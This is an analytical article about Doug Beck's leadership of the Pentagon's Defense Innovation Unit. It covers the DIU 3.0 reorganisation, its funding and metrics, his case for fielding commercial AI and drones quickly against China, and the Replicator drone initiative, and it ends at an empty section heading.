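# Doug Beck on commercial AI, autonomy and Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit

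## Doug Beck, the Defense Innovation Unit and the DIU 3.0 plan

Doug Beck is an American technology executive and Navy Reserve captain who directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) from May 2023 to August 2025. DIU is a Pentagon office, based in Silicon Valley, that brings commercial technology such as artificial intelligence, drones and satellite services into the US military. Beck argued that the military had to adopt this technology much faster and in much larger quantities to deter China from war. He reorganised the unit around that aim under a plan called DIU 3.0. He also helped to run Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap drones within two years.

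Beck came to the post from Apple, where he spent 13 years reporting directly to chief executive Tim Cook and leading businesses in Asia, the Americas and worldwide. While at Apple, he also served in the Navy Reserve. The biographical note in his *DIU 3.0* (2024) lists more than 26 years of service, many of them in the Indo-Pacific, and work with a joint special operations task force in Iraq and Afghanistan. He led DIU's reserve component from the unit's founding in 2015 until 2019, and Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin brought him back in the spring of 2023 to run the whole unit.

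### How the Pentagon buys, and how DIU buys

The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force control most of the money for military equipment. Each service normally specifies its needs in detail, wins a place for them in a multi-year budget as a "programme of record", and only then buys in quantity. Planners therefore have to name a product two or three years before the money arrives. Beck (2025), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, told a House subcommittee that planners cannot do this for hardware or software that does not exist yet.

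The calendar is one of several obstacles. In *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, cites defence experts who blame the Pentagon's limited grasp of new technology, its long buying timelines and its trouble getting working commercial products to the people who would use them. Some companies also stay away because government contracts can require special accounting systems. A product that does well in trials may wait years for steady funding, a gap known as the valley of death. In his 2024 plan, Beck conceded that technology investors had largely good reason to see the Pentagon as a bad customer.

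Secretary of Defense Ash Carter founded DIU in 2015 to rebuild the military's links with Silicon Valley. A year later the unit began creating its own buying process, the commercial solutions opening, which starts from a problem instead of a specification. DIU staff and a military partner work out what the partner needs, check that a commercial market for it exists, and publish a broad problem statement. In a first phase of about ten days, companies answer with a paper of up to five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides. DIU and the partner invite the most promising companies to pitch, request full proposals from the best of those, and negotiate.

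The resulting contract is an "other transaction", a federal agreement that falls outside most procurement regulations. DIU aims to sign it 60 to 90 days after receiving a proposal and to finish the prototype within 12 to 24 months. If the prototype succeeds and the company won the prototype award in a competition, the Pentagon may sign a production contract without a second competition. DIU calls this step a transition.

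In 2021 DIU hired a company new to Pentagon work to upgrade the cameras and eye-safe lasers that track and warn aircraft near Washington's controlled airspace. According to Beck (2024), in *Outpacing China*, a production agreement for the Air Force followed in early 2023, worth $12.5 million with a ceiling of $100 million, and a separate Pentagon fund paid $16.8 million towards the first installations. The Navy moved more slowly in its search for a small undersea vehicle. Two prototypes were complete in 2019, but the Navy did not sign a production contract for one of them until 2023.

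Beck illustrated how much faster fielding could be with an Army project to equip companies, units of up to 200 soldiers, with small drones. In June 2023 the Army approved a requirement for aircraft that could carry different payloads for reconnaissance and finding targets. They also had to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. DIU put $15 million of its fiscal 2024 money into the project, which let the Army prototype and deploy the drones while it arranged its own funding for later years. Beck told Congress about the project mainly to show what flexible funding can do. He said it went from idea to first fielding in six months, compared with an average of two to five years under Middle Tier Acquisition, the Pentagon's usual fast track.

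The six-month figure slightly overstates the speed of the process. Congress did not pass the fiscal 2024 money until late March 2024, nine months after the Army had approved the requirement, so the six months cannot have started with that approval. They show how fast a project can move once it has funding. First fielding is also well short of adoption across a service, and in May 2025 the Army was still working money for larger purchases into its future budgets.

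### What DIU 3.0 changed

Austin had told Beck to find a way to increase the unit's impact. Beck's team held more than 300 discussions with officials, companies, investors and others, and the unit announced the plan in August 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose board Beck sat on from 2015 to 2023, published the full public version in February 2024.

Beck divided the unit's work into three phases. In DIU 1.0, it connected the Pentagon with technology companies. In DIU 2.0, it set out to prove that commercial products could solve real military problems quickly, and judged itself by speed, by the private investment it drew on and by the number and share of prototypes that reached users. DIU 3.0 was to deliver "strategic impact", which Beck defined as helping to deter a major war or to win one. He judged that during the second phase the forces had rarely adopted DIU's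 prototypes widely enough to make a material difference to the most important war plans. He thought more successful prototypes would not fix this, so the unit would concentrate on the military's most critical capability gaps.

Beck's staff chose projects using a matrix that rated how much each would help to deter or win a major war and how well it suited what DIU alone can do. Projects that scored high on both got the unit's full attention and resources. If a project mattered but suited another office better, DIU would find it a home there and support it. DIU would be selective about projects that suited it but mattered less, taking them on, for instance, to develop methods that the top projects needed, and would drop the rest. One of DIU's portfolio directors told GAO that the unit had already begun turning down projects it might once have accepted.

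The plan had eight lines of effort:

- focus on critical gaps, with DIU staff placed among the forces that have them
- work with the services and other offices able to buy at scale
- turn the Pentagon's scattered innovation offices into a community
- deepen the partnership with commercial technology companies
- do the same with allies
- build trust and momentum
- retool DIU itself, chiefly its staffing and slow hiring
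- advise the Secretary and Deputy Secretary on commercial technology

The first two belong together because combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces in a region or for a particular mission, know what they would lack in a war but usually cannot buy it. The services hold the purchasing budgets. Beck therefore placed a senior DIU official at Indo-Pacific Command as deputy director and chief technology officer of a new directorate for speeding up technology projects, and another official with the European Command group that assists Ukraine. He also promised that DIU would work on a project only if a service had agreed that it wanted the result. By May 2025 every project had to have a "pathway to scale", meaning a partnership with a service or another organisation able to buy in quantity.

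In his testimony that month, Beck said DIU 3.0 had five lines of effort: focus, scale, synergy, commercial leverage, and allies and partners. These match the first five of the eight lines from 2024. The other three, which covered trust, the unit's own staffing and advice to the Pentagon's leaders, were no longer separate lines, though better hiring was still among Beck's requests to Congress.

### Rank, law and money

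In 2023 and 2024, DIU gained rank, a statutory basis and a budget, but it could not order a military service to buy anything.

The first change was to DIU's rank. In April 2023 Austin moved the unit out from under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, where it had sat since 2018, and had its director report directly to him. DIU had also reported directly to the Secretary from 2016 to 2018, and it would later lose that access again. Beck also joined the steering group that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs used to handle urgent technology problems, and he chaired the working group beneath it. In December 2023 Congress put the arrangement into law. Section 913 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 made the director a principal staff assistant to the Secretary, the Pentagon's main liaison with start-ups, technology companies and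 venture investors, and the coordinator of other Pentagon offices on commercial technology.

Money made the largest practical difference. Between fiscal 2016 and 2023, DIU's partners had supplied more than 90% of the roughly $1.7 billion committed to its prototypes, so it depended on finding partners with money available. The push to change this came from the House of Representatives. For fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, the Pentagon requested only about $105 million to $120 million for DIU, depending on which affiliated programmes are counted. House appropriators, led on defence by Ken Calvert of California, proposed more than $1 billion.

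*Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform* (Thomas, 2023) describes the dispute that followed. The House members wanted a "hedge portfolio" of drones, satellites, communications equipment and AI that the military could field within one to three years. It would protect against weaknesses in existing weapons and the risk of relying on the few companies that make them. The members cited the war in Ukraine and noted that the sum was about 0.1% of the Pentagon's total request. The idea drew on proposals by Beck's predecessor, Mike Brown, and Rear Admiral Lorin Selby.

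Senate appropriators offered DIU only a small increase. They thought the Pentagon already had ample authority to buy flexibly, and they were putting over $1.2 billion into existing funds for promising prototypes. They feared that faster buying would bypass controls against waste and rising costs, and that spreading authority among innovation offices would weaken the officials who ordinarily run acquisition.

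The compromise largely followed the House on funding. It gave DIU $983 million, up from $191 million, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* (2024). The conditions reflected the Senate's caution, as negotiators replaced the hedge-portfolio language and required DIU to account for its programmes and for the staff and powers it would need. Some reports give $946.5 million for the same year, which excludes two small programmes for start-ups and innovators that Beck was folding into the unit.

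For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon again requested little for DIU, $109.6 million according to Defense Daily's *House Defense Appropriators Again Generous With Funding Recommendation For DIU*. The House panel proposed $1.3 billion, but that sum covered several innovation programmes. Albon (2024), in *House lawmakers propose $1.3 billion for Pentagon innovation*, put the addition for DIU initiatives at just over $500 million. Congress ultimately passed no regular defence budget. For the first time, the Pentagon spent a whole year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly carries over the previous year's funding levels, according to Air Force Times' *Uncertainty is the only constant in the Pentagon's budget outlook* (2025). DIU's share fell by about a fifth that year.

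The fiscal 2026 request was the first to match what Congress had been giving DIU. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) lists $979 million, but only $48 million of that was ordinary funding. The Pentagon expected the rest from the 2025 reconciliation law, which Congress passed outside the annual spending bills. Janes reported that the law set aside $2 billion to expand DIU's work on scaling commercial technology. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), issued under the name the Pentagon adopted in September 2025, shows a planned $2.26 billion from the law across DIU's budget lines.

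| Fiscal year | Pentagon request | Ordinary funding enacted | Planned from the 2025 reconciliation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $105–120 million | $983 million | none |
| 2025 | $110 million | $774 million | none |
| 2026 | $979 million, including $930 million in reconciliation money | $425 million | $2.26 billion |

In May 2025 Beck asked Congress to extend the flexible funding of 2024, both at DIU and to the services, in return for the same openness about how they spent it. He proposed "portfolios of record", which would fund a field of technology and leave the choice of product until later. At present, moving appropriated money from one purpose to another is called "reprogramming" and needs congressional approval above a set threshold. Replicator had to use this process. Beck also asked lawmakers to tolerate more financial and reputational risk, and told them that companies and investors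 would invest in defence only if they saw consistent demand. By that standard the record is mixed. DIU's 2026 funding was its largest ever, but the ordinary part was less than half the 2024 figure, and a one-off law supplied the rest.

### What the results measure

Beck reported the unit's results to the House subcommittee on 6 May 2025. The title page of his statement misprints the year as 2024, but the calendar shown with the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* confirms the date. He said DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 vendors since its founding. More than 91% of the vendors were "nontraditional" contractors, broadly companies that had not recently done defence work under the full federal accounting rules, and 32% of the vendors were new to Pentagon contracts. The cumulative transition rate was 56%, up from 51% a year earlier.

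These figures are good evidence that DIU can draw new companies into defence work, but much weaker evidence of whether the forces use the products. DIU counts a transition when a completed prototype leads to a production or service contract with a government buyer, so an order for a handful of systems counts the same as an order for thousands. By the end of fiscal 2023, DIU had made 450 awards and moved 62 into production, but its 51% transition rate counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. DIU's figure of more than $5.5 billion for the resulting contracts is their combined ceiling, the most the government could spend under them.

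A higher rate would not necessarily be better, either. DIU officials told GAO that about half was a reasonable level of risk, and a unit could raise its rate by choosing safer projects. The yearly count is also hard to interpret. DIU reported 17 transitions in fiscal 2022 and 13 in fiscal 2024, which might mean that it had slowed down or that it was doing fewer, larger projects, as Beck intended.

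DIU had not set the targets that would help to distinguish the two. Its plan called for measurable DIU 3.0 goals by February 2024, but GAO found in September that it still had none. Officials said they were concentrating on carrying out the strategy and the budget, which Congress had by then multiplied fivefold. GAO also checked an older target of making awards within 60 to 90 days and found that 85% of awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 had taken longer, averaging about 172 days. DIU kept the target but described it as an ideal that it could not achieve soon.

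William Russell, who directed GAO's review, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly, and that goals would now help its leaders judge progress and correct course. DIU agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations. In May 2025 it replied that it was setting up a working group to write numerical targets and deadlines, and would include them in its annual assessment for fiscal 2026. GAO's page for *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) records that reply and lists all six recommendations as open. Beck resigned in August 2025, before fiscal 2026 began.

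## Why Beck wanted commercial AI in the military quickly

From 2023 onwards Beck made much the same case to Congress, investors and conference audiences. It rests on four premises:

- private companies lead in most of the technology that matters to the military
- the United States may have only a few years to strengthen its position against China
- equipment in a modern war goes out of date within weeks unless its makers keep updating it
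- when officials delay out of caution, the danger passes to the troops who would have to fight

These led him to call for faster and larger purchases. He wanted commercial technology alongside the ships, aircraft and missiles that the military develops for itself.

### Commercial leadership

In his 2024 plan, Beck wrote that commercial firms led progress in 11 of the 14 technology areas that the Pentagon classed as critical. He attributed this to the size of their markets. Companies that serve billions of consumers constantly test, refine and replace their products, and research for defence alone cannot keep up. Richard Fontaine wrote in the plan's foreword that the share of the world's research and development funded by US defence spending fell from about 36% in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019.

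The count of 11 is a rough measure. It gives every area equal weight, and a company can lead a field without making anything that would survive in combat. The count is also based on an old list, since Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has cut the 14 areas to six. He discussed the decision with the investor Joe Lonsdale in an interview published in January 2026.

A more serious difficulty is that China can use commercial technology too. Beck acknowledged to Congress in February 2024 that potential adversaries could easily obtain some of the same products. GovCIO's *DOD's Tech Advantage Hinges on Commercial Collaboration, Says DIU Director* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke on a panel with Beck in 2025 and cited an Australian survey in which China had overtaken the United States in most of 64 strategic technologies. Beck's answer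 was that the advantage would go to whichever side put the technology to military use first.

That answer is weaker for AI than for most hardware. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries can copy the logic of the public AI models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy would lack the Pentagon's own data and the software that links a model to sensors and headquarters, so the United States would keep some advantage. But the lead from adopting a public model early could be short.

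### The 2027 date

Beck wanted to move quickly because China could be ready to invade Taiwan before many of the Pentagon's major modernisation programmes delivered. He wrote in 2024 that Xi Jinping had told China's forces to be ready to invade as early as 2027. Many of the Pentagon's programmes would not deliver until early in the 2030s, and the submarines planned with Britain and Australia would arrive in the 2030s and 2040s. Commercial products were among the few things that could reach American forces sooner. Beck added that war with China was "neither imminent nor inevitable".

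An order to be ready to invade by 2027 is not a decision to invade that year. The headline of the Associated Press article that Beck cited for the date is about China's doubts over its ability to invade. This is compatible with his argument, since deterrence works by giving Chinese leaders reasons to doubt that an invasion would succeed, but it makes 2027 a poor deadline. If Xi has not settled on a date, buying better equipment more slowly might deter China more than rushing to buy whatever is available.

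Beck's side can reply that equipment takes a long time to arrive. At the Aspen Security Forum's July 2023 panel *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge*, Christian Brose said that preparing for 2027 could not start in 2027, because troops would have to fight with what the Pentagon bought in 2023 and 2024. Brose was chief strategy officer of Anduril, which sells drones and other autonomous weapons to the military, so he had a commercial interest in making this argument. It is still sound, and it applies to any date in the late 2020s.

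### Updates within weeks

In May 2025 Beck told Congress that the Pentagon must be able to update many of its systems "within weeks or even days", or they might be obsolete before they were built. His evidence came mainly from electronic warfare in Ukraine, where each side jams or misleads the other's radio and navigation signals. In spring 2024, at the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Frontline Innovations*, he said these conditions could change in three months, three weeks or three days. The Pentagon normally waited three to ten years before updating a weapon.

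There is good evidence that small drones, their radios and their software age quickly. That evidence does not apply to a submarine's hull or an aircraft's engines, although the electronics inside them may also age quickly.

If drones can become obsolete before they leave the factory, thousands built under Beck's own programme and stored in peacetime may be out of date when a war begins. New software would solve part of the problem, but a new radio or camera means replacing parts. Rapid obsolescence is therefore at least as good an argument for flexible factories and update contracts as for a large stockpile. Brose similarly said at Aspen that early versions of these weapons will fail, and that what counts is how quickly the makers can improve them with the people who use them.

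Fast updates also make testing harder. Any change to software that identifies targets can introduce errors, and a cycle of a few weeks leaves little time to find them. Beck said traditional methods of buying, testing and fielding could not keep up with the pace in Ukraine. He did not explain in his testimony how quicker tests would catch these errors.

### Risk and uncertainty

Beck thought that the Pentagon used the word "risk" for the wrong things. A Naval Postgraduate School newsletter reports his remarks at a conference in Austin in August 2023. By risk he meant the danger to young troops sent into combat after officials had made the wrong decision. Much of what officials call risk is only uncertainty, as he put it in 2025. An official who cannot tell whether a start-up's prototype will work faces uncertainty. The risk falls on the soldier who goes to war without it. (Economists use the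 words differently: for them, risk has known odds and uncertainty does not.)

Beck concluded that layers of caution moved risk from officials to troops rather than removing it. In his 2024 plan he called this an "unforgivable pattern". He therefore asked Congress to tolerate more financial risk, reputational risk and what he called process risk, in order to reduce the risk to missions, the forces and the country. He also thought that clearer talk about risk would help companies judge and price the risk of working for the military.

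This argument is persuasive where caution means paperwork. A failed prototype costs money and embarrasses someone, while years of delay could lead to deaths. But AI can fail in ways that Beck's three acceptable kinds of risk do not cover. If software mistakes a friendly vehicle or a bus for an enemy one, people may die because the military moved too fast. Safety tests and legal reviews exist partly to prevent this, but they are also part of the process Beck wanted to speed up. An official applying his rule would first have to identify which checks protect lives rather than careers.

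Beck could answer that DIU did not ask anyone to skip tests. It tries a prototype with military users before a production contract follows, and he wrote that all the risks he wanted officials to accept could be managed. He expected attitudes to change gradually. Vergun (2024), in *Defense Innovation Delivering Critical Capabilities to Warfighters at Speed and Scale*, quotes him saying that the way to change a culture of risk aversion "is with success".

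### The drone comparison

Beck's best-known evidence for buying faster was a comparison with Ukraine, which he had visited in December 2024. He told a House subcommittee on 1 May 2025 that the Pentagon planned to buy about 4,000 drones that year, while Ukraine was making and using more than 4,000 a day (Beck, 2025, *Small UAS and Counter-Small UAS*).

His other figures suggest he understated the gap. He said Ukraine used more than 150,000 drones a month, made roughly two million in 2024 and was on course for nearly three million in 2025. The headline of the *Kyiv Post* article he cited for the 2025 forecast gives a lower number, 2.5 million, but even that is about 6,800 a day. Output has probably grown since. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* puts Ukraine's production capacity at about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and a projected seven million in 2026,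 though actual production may be lower.

| Measure | Per year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon purchases planned for 2025 | about 4,000 | 11 |
| Ukrainian production, 2024 | about 2 million | 5,500 |
| Ukrainian production, 2025 forecast | nearly 3 million | 8,200 |
| Ukrainian capacity, 2026 projection | 7 million | 19,000 |

Beck also worried about China's lead in making drones. He said that China made more than a hundred drones for every one made in the United States. Chinese companies held 70% of the world's consumer drone market and 90% of the American one. Parts made elsewhere were scarce and often cost three to five times as much, and disruptions to Chinese supplies had already affected American firms that sell drones to the military. The market shares show that China could turn its factories to making small drones in a war more easily than the United States could, though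 they do not measure China's military fleet.

The comparison with Ukraine counts very different drones as equal. Most of Ukraine's drones are small first-person-view aircraft, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Beck called them "pretty simple and awful" and said they used Chinese parts. Others are much larger. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Kateryna Bondar describes crop-spraying drones that Ukrainians have turned into bombers able to fly well behind the front line and return. Beck did not break down either country's total by range, payload or price.

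Those differences matter a great deal for Taiwan. In Ukraine, the armies face each other along a land front, where a drone that flies 10 or 20 kilometres can reach plenty of targets. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and American bases are much farther away. Short-range drones could help troops already on the island, but US forces would also need long-range aircraft and boats, which cost more. Under Beck, DIU used its Artemis project to obtain prototypes of long-range attack drones from four suppliers in four months, and two of the suppliers worked with Ukrainian firms.

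Ukraine is also at war, whereas the United States was buying for peacetime and did not have thousands of lost drones to replace each day. The best answer to this objection is in *U.S. Support for Ukraine Would be Cheap at Twice the Price*, an opinion piece that The Cipher Brief lists on Beck's author page. It argues that Americans tend to mobilise only after losing the first battle, and that a future war would probably move too fast for them to catch up.

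The Pentagon cannot simply copy Ukraine's method either, because US law restricts it from buying drones with Chinese components. DIU's Blue UAS list identifies drones that meet these rules. DIU designed the list in 2020 for a market of one or two dozen companies, but by 2025 there were hundreds. Beck was rebuilding the system to certify more drones, and the list had gained an American first-person-view drone whose maker was approaching Ukrainian levels of cost and output. The comparison with Ukraine is strong evidence that American industry could not yet supply a long drone war, but much weaker evidence of how many drones the Pentagon should own, or which kinds.

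### What commercial AI meant in practice

Two projects show what Beck wanted AI to do. Thunderforge uses generative AI to help headquarters plan military operations. To plan for a whole region, staff have to bring together intelligence, the positions of forces, supplies and possible enemy responses, and they often need a long time to compare the options. Beck told Congress that Thunderforge would let the combatant commands analyse information and develop plans more quickly. He later said it would help planners work at the speed and complexity of a modern battlefield, across different levels of secrecy.

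Beck said that Thunderforge supports planners and that people still choose a plan and give the orders. He did not say how they should check its work. Checking matters because a draft can read well and still rest on a false assumption, and staff who receive many drafts quickly may examine each one less closely. In May 2025 Thunderforge was a prototype due to be demonstrated at exercises with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, whose needs had shaped its design. Beck's accounts end in mid-2025 and do not show whether the commands went on to use it routinely.

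Automatic target recognition is closer to the use of force. Developers train software on many labelled images until it can pick out objects such as vehicles in video or other sensor data. Beck considered this critical to the success of drones. DIU worked on it with Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to apply AI to imagery, which by then belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. DIU brought in commercial software and worked with other Pentagon offices on data, software interfaces and updates so that the government could afford to keep the software current.

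Recognising a target and deciding to attack it are separate steps. While Beck ran DIU, Pentagon policy required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every shot. How much a person decides depends on the system. An analyst can study a vehicle marked on a screen and reject it as a target. If a drone uses recognition software to continue an attack after jamming cuts its radio link, the operator must decide before the link is lost. Beck did not say which of these arrangements he had in mind.

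GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2026) features Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven. The project started in 2017 as a way to process drone footage but has grown far beyond that, and AI-assisted targeting is now central to how the Pentagon talks about war. The podcast's summary describes the rollout as fast but unreliable, with algorithms that fail when the battlefield changes and operators who click through recommendations with little ability to question them.

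Manson's reporting partly supports Beck, since software that fails in new conditions needs frequent updates. But it also exposes a weakness in relying on a human to make the final decision. If the software produces recommendations faster than people can assess them, a person may approve one without much judgement.

### AI risk and human control

Beck said little in public about human control of weapons. He did not discuss it in his written testimony of February 2024, his two written statements of May 2025 or his remarks at Aspen in 2023. He came closest when discussing defence against drones. He wanted AI to reduce the burden on operators and help them match a weapon to a threat almost instantly, so a person would still decide but would have very little time to do so.

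Beck spoke about AI risk more directly at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024, after a lawyer in the audience asked about the government's AI policies. He said that people should be clear about which use of AI they mean, and that DIU was working with other offices, including the National Security Agency, on responsible use. He called it "a losing strategy" to concentrate on defence and control because the technology seemed frightening. He said the United States would understand the risks best by working with AI "responsibly", and that in some cases the best defence against AI would be AI. He did not say what responsible use would rule out.

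By November 2026, more than a year after leaving DIU, Beck was describing the danger much more broadly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's $1.5 Trillion Ask*, he listed the management of AI among "species level" risks, along with pandemics and climate change. He specifically mentioned the use of AI in cybersecurity, nuclear command and biological manufacturing. He said no country could handle these risks alone and that dealing with them required a working international system. He saw China, Russia and others as threats to that system, along with some of the United States' own actions.

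Beck continued to discuss competition with China after he left DIU. In *AI, hypersonics and the future of defence innovation with Doug Beck*, a United States Studies Centre podcast that introduces him as the unit's former director, he discusses how the United States is using AI and other technology to get ahead of China, or catch up with it.

The two positions can be compatible. If deterrence prevents a war over Taiwan, it also helps preserve the international system that Beck considers necessary. A government that uses AI is likely to know more about the technology's faults, which should help it negotiate sensible limits. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would not stop anyone from buying reconnaissance drones.

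If the Pentagon shortens its tests because it fears China is moving faster, China has a reason to do the same, and both may field systems they do not fully understand. Beck's account of risk deals with the harm to the United States if it moves too slowly. It does not obviously cover a danger that grows because both countries are hurrying. He could reply, probably correctly, that American restraint alone would not slow China down, but that is a reason to agree on limits with China rather than leave them until later.

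Beck did not say where speed should give way to such limits. That is easy to decide for reconnaissance drones and nuclear launch systems, but harder for Thunderforge, because any plan for a major war with China has to account for Chinese nuclear weapons. If both countries used AI to plan faster, their leaders could have less time to stop a crisis from becoming a war.

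## Replicator: the attempt to field thousands of expendable drones in two years

On 28 August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of attritable autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. She wanted them to help offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She called the initiative Replicator because it was also meant to create a buying process the Pentagon could repeat for other urgent needs. Beck had run DIU for about three months, and Replicator became the largest test of his argument that the military could buy commercial technology quickly and in quantity.

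People who took part in Replicator have supplied most of the public information about it. *Move Fast and Scale*, published in June 2026, is an insiders' history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter and proposed the initiative's name. For *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Harvard master's project, Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025) drew on 29 interviews, including with Beck, senior DIU staff and executives of two companies that sold drones to the initiative. They regretted not hearing from companies that had failed to win contracts. Michael Harteveldt had worked for DIU's deputy director in the summer of 2024. Both accounts are more reliable as descriptions of the process than as assessments of how well it worked.

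### Who ran it

Hicks conceived and drove the initiative. In June 2023 her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on delivering one thing quickly and fix obstacles along the way. Hicks chose uncrewed systems because she thought the services had neglected them for decades. Indo-Pacific Command had also recently told her how such systems could help against China, and they topped the list of projects it wanted DIU to speed up.

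Beck's unit, which Hicks called the "engine room", coordinated the work. The services ran most of the purchases and would have to train troops and maintain the equipment afterwards. Hicks could have created a central buying office, but Senate appropriators wanted the services in charge, and she believed that earlier centrally run reforms had left the services' own buying offices unchanged.

Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Christopher Grady, co-chaired the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which brought the service secretaries and combatant commanders together every three months. Beck's working group met monthly, resolved the issues it could and passed the rest up to Hicks and Grady. The steering group's charter required it to concentrate on one military gap at a time, for 18 months. Aditi Kumar, Beck's principal deputy, worked through problems with other Pentagon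 offices and represented DIU at dozens of briefings for Congress.

### Choosing the systems

Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that the military needs a product, which can take up to two years. Hicks announced Replicator without a formal requirement. The services then nominated systems while DIU and others checked whether companies could make enough of them. Officials confirmed the military need together on secure calls instead of passing memos from office to office.

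DIU still needed validated requirements to get funding approved, although Haley and colleagues describe this as a bypass. It asked the Joint Staff to find existing requirements that matched the chosen systems. The process was faster mainly because the steps ran at the same time and some of the paperwork was done afterwards. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement, and the first deliveries followed in May 2024. She approved a second group that summer.

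Some of the products were already on the market or close to it, and others were riskier. At the Brookings Institution's August 2025 panel discussion, *Replicator and Beyond*, Kumar said Replicator included both because mature products could reach the forces quickly, while bets on new ones would help more companies build up production, even if some of them missed the deadline.

| System | Purpose | Service |
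|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Loitering munition, which circles until an operator picks a target and then dives into it | Army |
| Altius-600 (Anduril), armed version | Loitering munition | Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) | Small reconnaissance drone with rotors | Army |
| C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Small reconnaissance drone | Army |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Experimental aircraft meant to make long-range strikes cheaper | Air Force |
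| PRIME boats | Small uncrewed boats meant to intercept enemy vessels | Navy |

The Ghost-X and C-100 came from the Army project for company-level drones that Beck had cited to Congress as an example of speed. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also lists an undersea vehicle, Anduril's Dive-LD, which the Pentagon reportedly chose. The Pentagon has released little information about how much these systems can do without an operator.

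### Money and contracts

Hicks announced in March 2024 that Replicator would cost about $1 billion over two years. That is about $500 million a year, or roughly 0.06% of the defence budget, compared with the 0.5% or so she had told reporters to expect in November 2023.

Even this small sum was hard to find, because the Pentagon had sent Congress its budget for fiscal 2024 before Replicator existed. So it asked to reprogram $300 million from programmes that were not spending their money on time. Haley and colleagues write that Congress approved the transfer, but according to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators took a faster route by cancelling the old funding and putting the money into the 2024 defence budget. That budget passed in March 2024, seven months after Replicator began.

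The second year went worse. The Pentagon requested $500 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress passed no regular defence budget. In July 2025, about eight weeks before the deadline, the reconciliation law included $500 million for the same kinds of systems. Hicks had already told those nominating products for the second group of systems to find the money themselves, except for shared software.

The services could often buy through contracts they already had. DIU used its own competitive process for newer products. It asked companies for small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and had signed three agreements by the summer. According to Beck, the prototypes had succeeded by the end of the year, which allowed the Navy to start negotiating for production. That was fast by Pentagon standards, but it left about eight months to build the boats in quantity.

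### Buying the software separately

A commander cannot make good use of thousands of drones if every type needs its own operators and controls. DIU therefore bought two kinds of software separately from the vehicles. Command-and-control software lets people direct different systems and stay connected to them when an enemy interferes with communications. Collaborative autonomy lets the vehicles share information and divide a task among themselves. DIU went from concept to contracts in five months and chose seven companies.

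Separate contracts for the drone and its software let the Pentagon improve the software without replacing the drone, and let software specialists compete for the work. But separate contracts also make faults harder to trace. Haley and colleagues point out that when a system fails, the vehicle maker and the software developer each have a reason to blame the other. Firms that build complete systems told Haley's team that one company should control both the vehicle and the software.

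DIU started this work late. Kumar said that in August 2023 she was thinking mainly about getting hardware out, and she credited Beck with more foresight. The team also spent about six months collecting test results and other data from across the Pentagon before developers could make full use of them.

In May 2025 Beck told Congress that the software would let different Replicator systems work together. Three months later Kumar said the technology was "not there yet", whether the drones were all of one type or mixed. She thought coordination became much harder above about 30 systems. A force of thousands can still fight in small groups, but the Pentagon had not shown that it could coordinate drones on the scale Replicator's supporters had in mind.

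### How many arrived

The Pentagon classified the exact target, so outsiders can check only the public promise of "multiple thousands". Beck told Congress in a written statement in May 2025 that this many systems would reach the forces that summer. He also wrote that Replicator 1 would "begin to field this summer", although Hicks had announced the first deliveries a year earlier.

The best public evidence on deliveries came from T.S. Allen at the Brookings event. Brookings introduced him as the former director of Replicator 1, while the Harvard study lists him as its strategy and policy lead. He said that when he left in about June 2025, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". At the end of August, a DIU official said deliveries of the Switchblade alone had reached the hundreds.

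The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that only hundreds of systems had arrived by the summer of 2025, but its source was Allen's figure from the Brookings event, not a separate count. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined whether the first group of systems could meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. It would have been the most useful independent check, but it is classified, and the office has not released even a redacted version.

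The Pentagon probably missed its deadline. To meet it, companies would have had to deliver well over a thousand systems in the last ten weeks or so. The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 September 2025 that delays were one reason the Pentagon had moved Replicator 1 out of DIU. Hicks and Sherman, who cite that article, say they do not know whether the initiative met its goal on time, but suggest it may have met it since.

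### Why deliveries were slow

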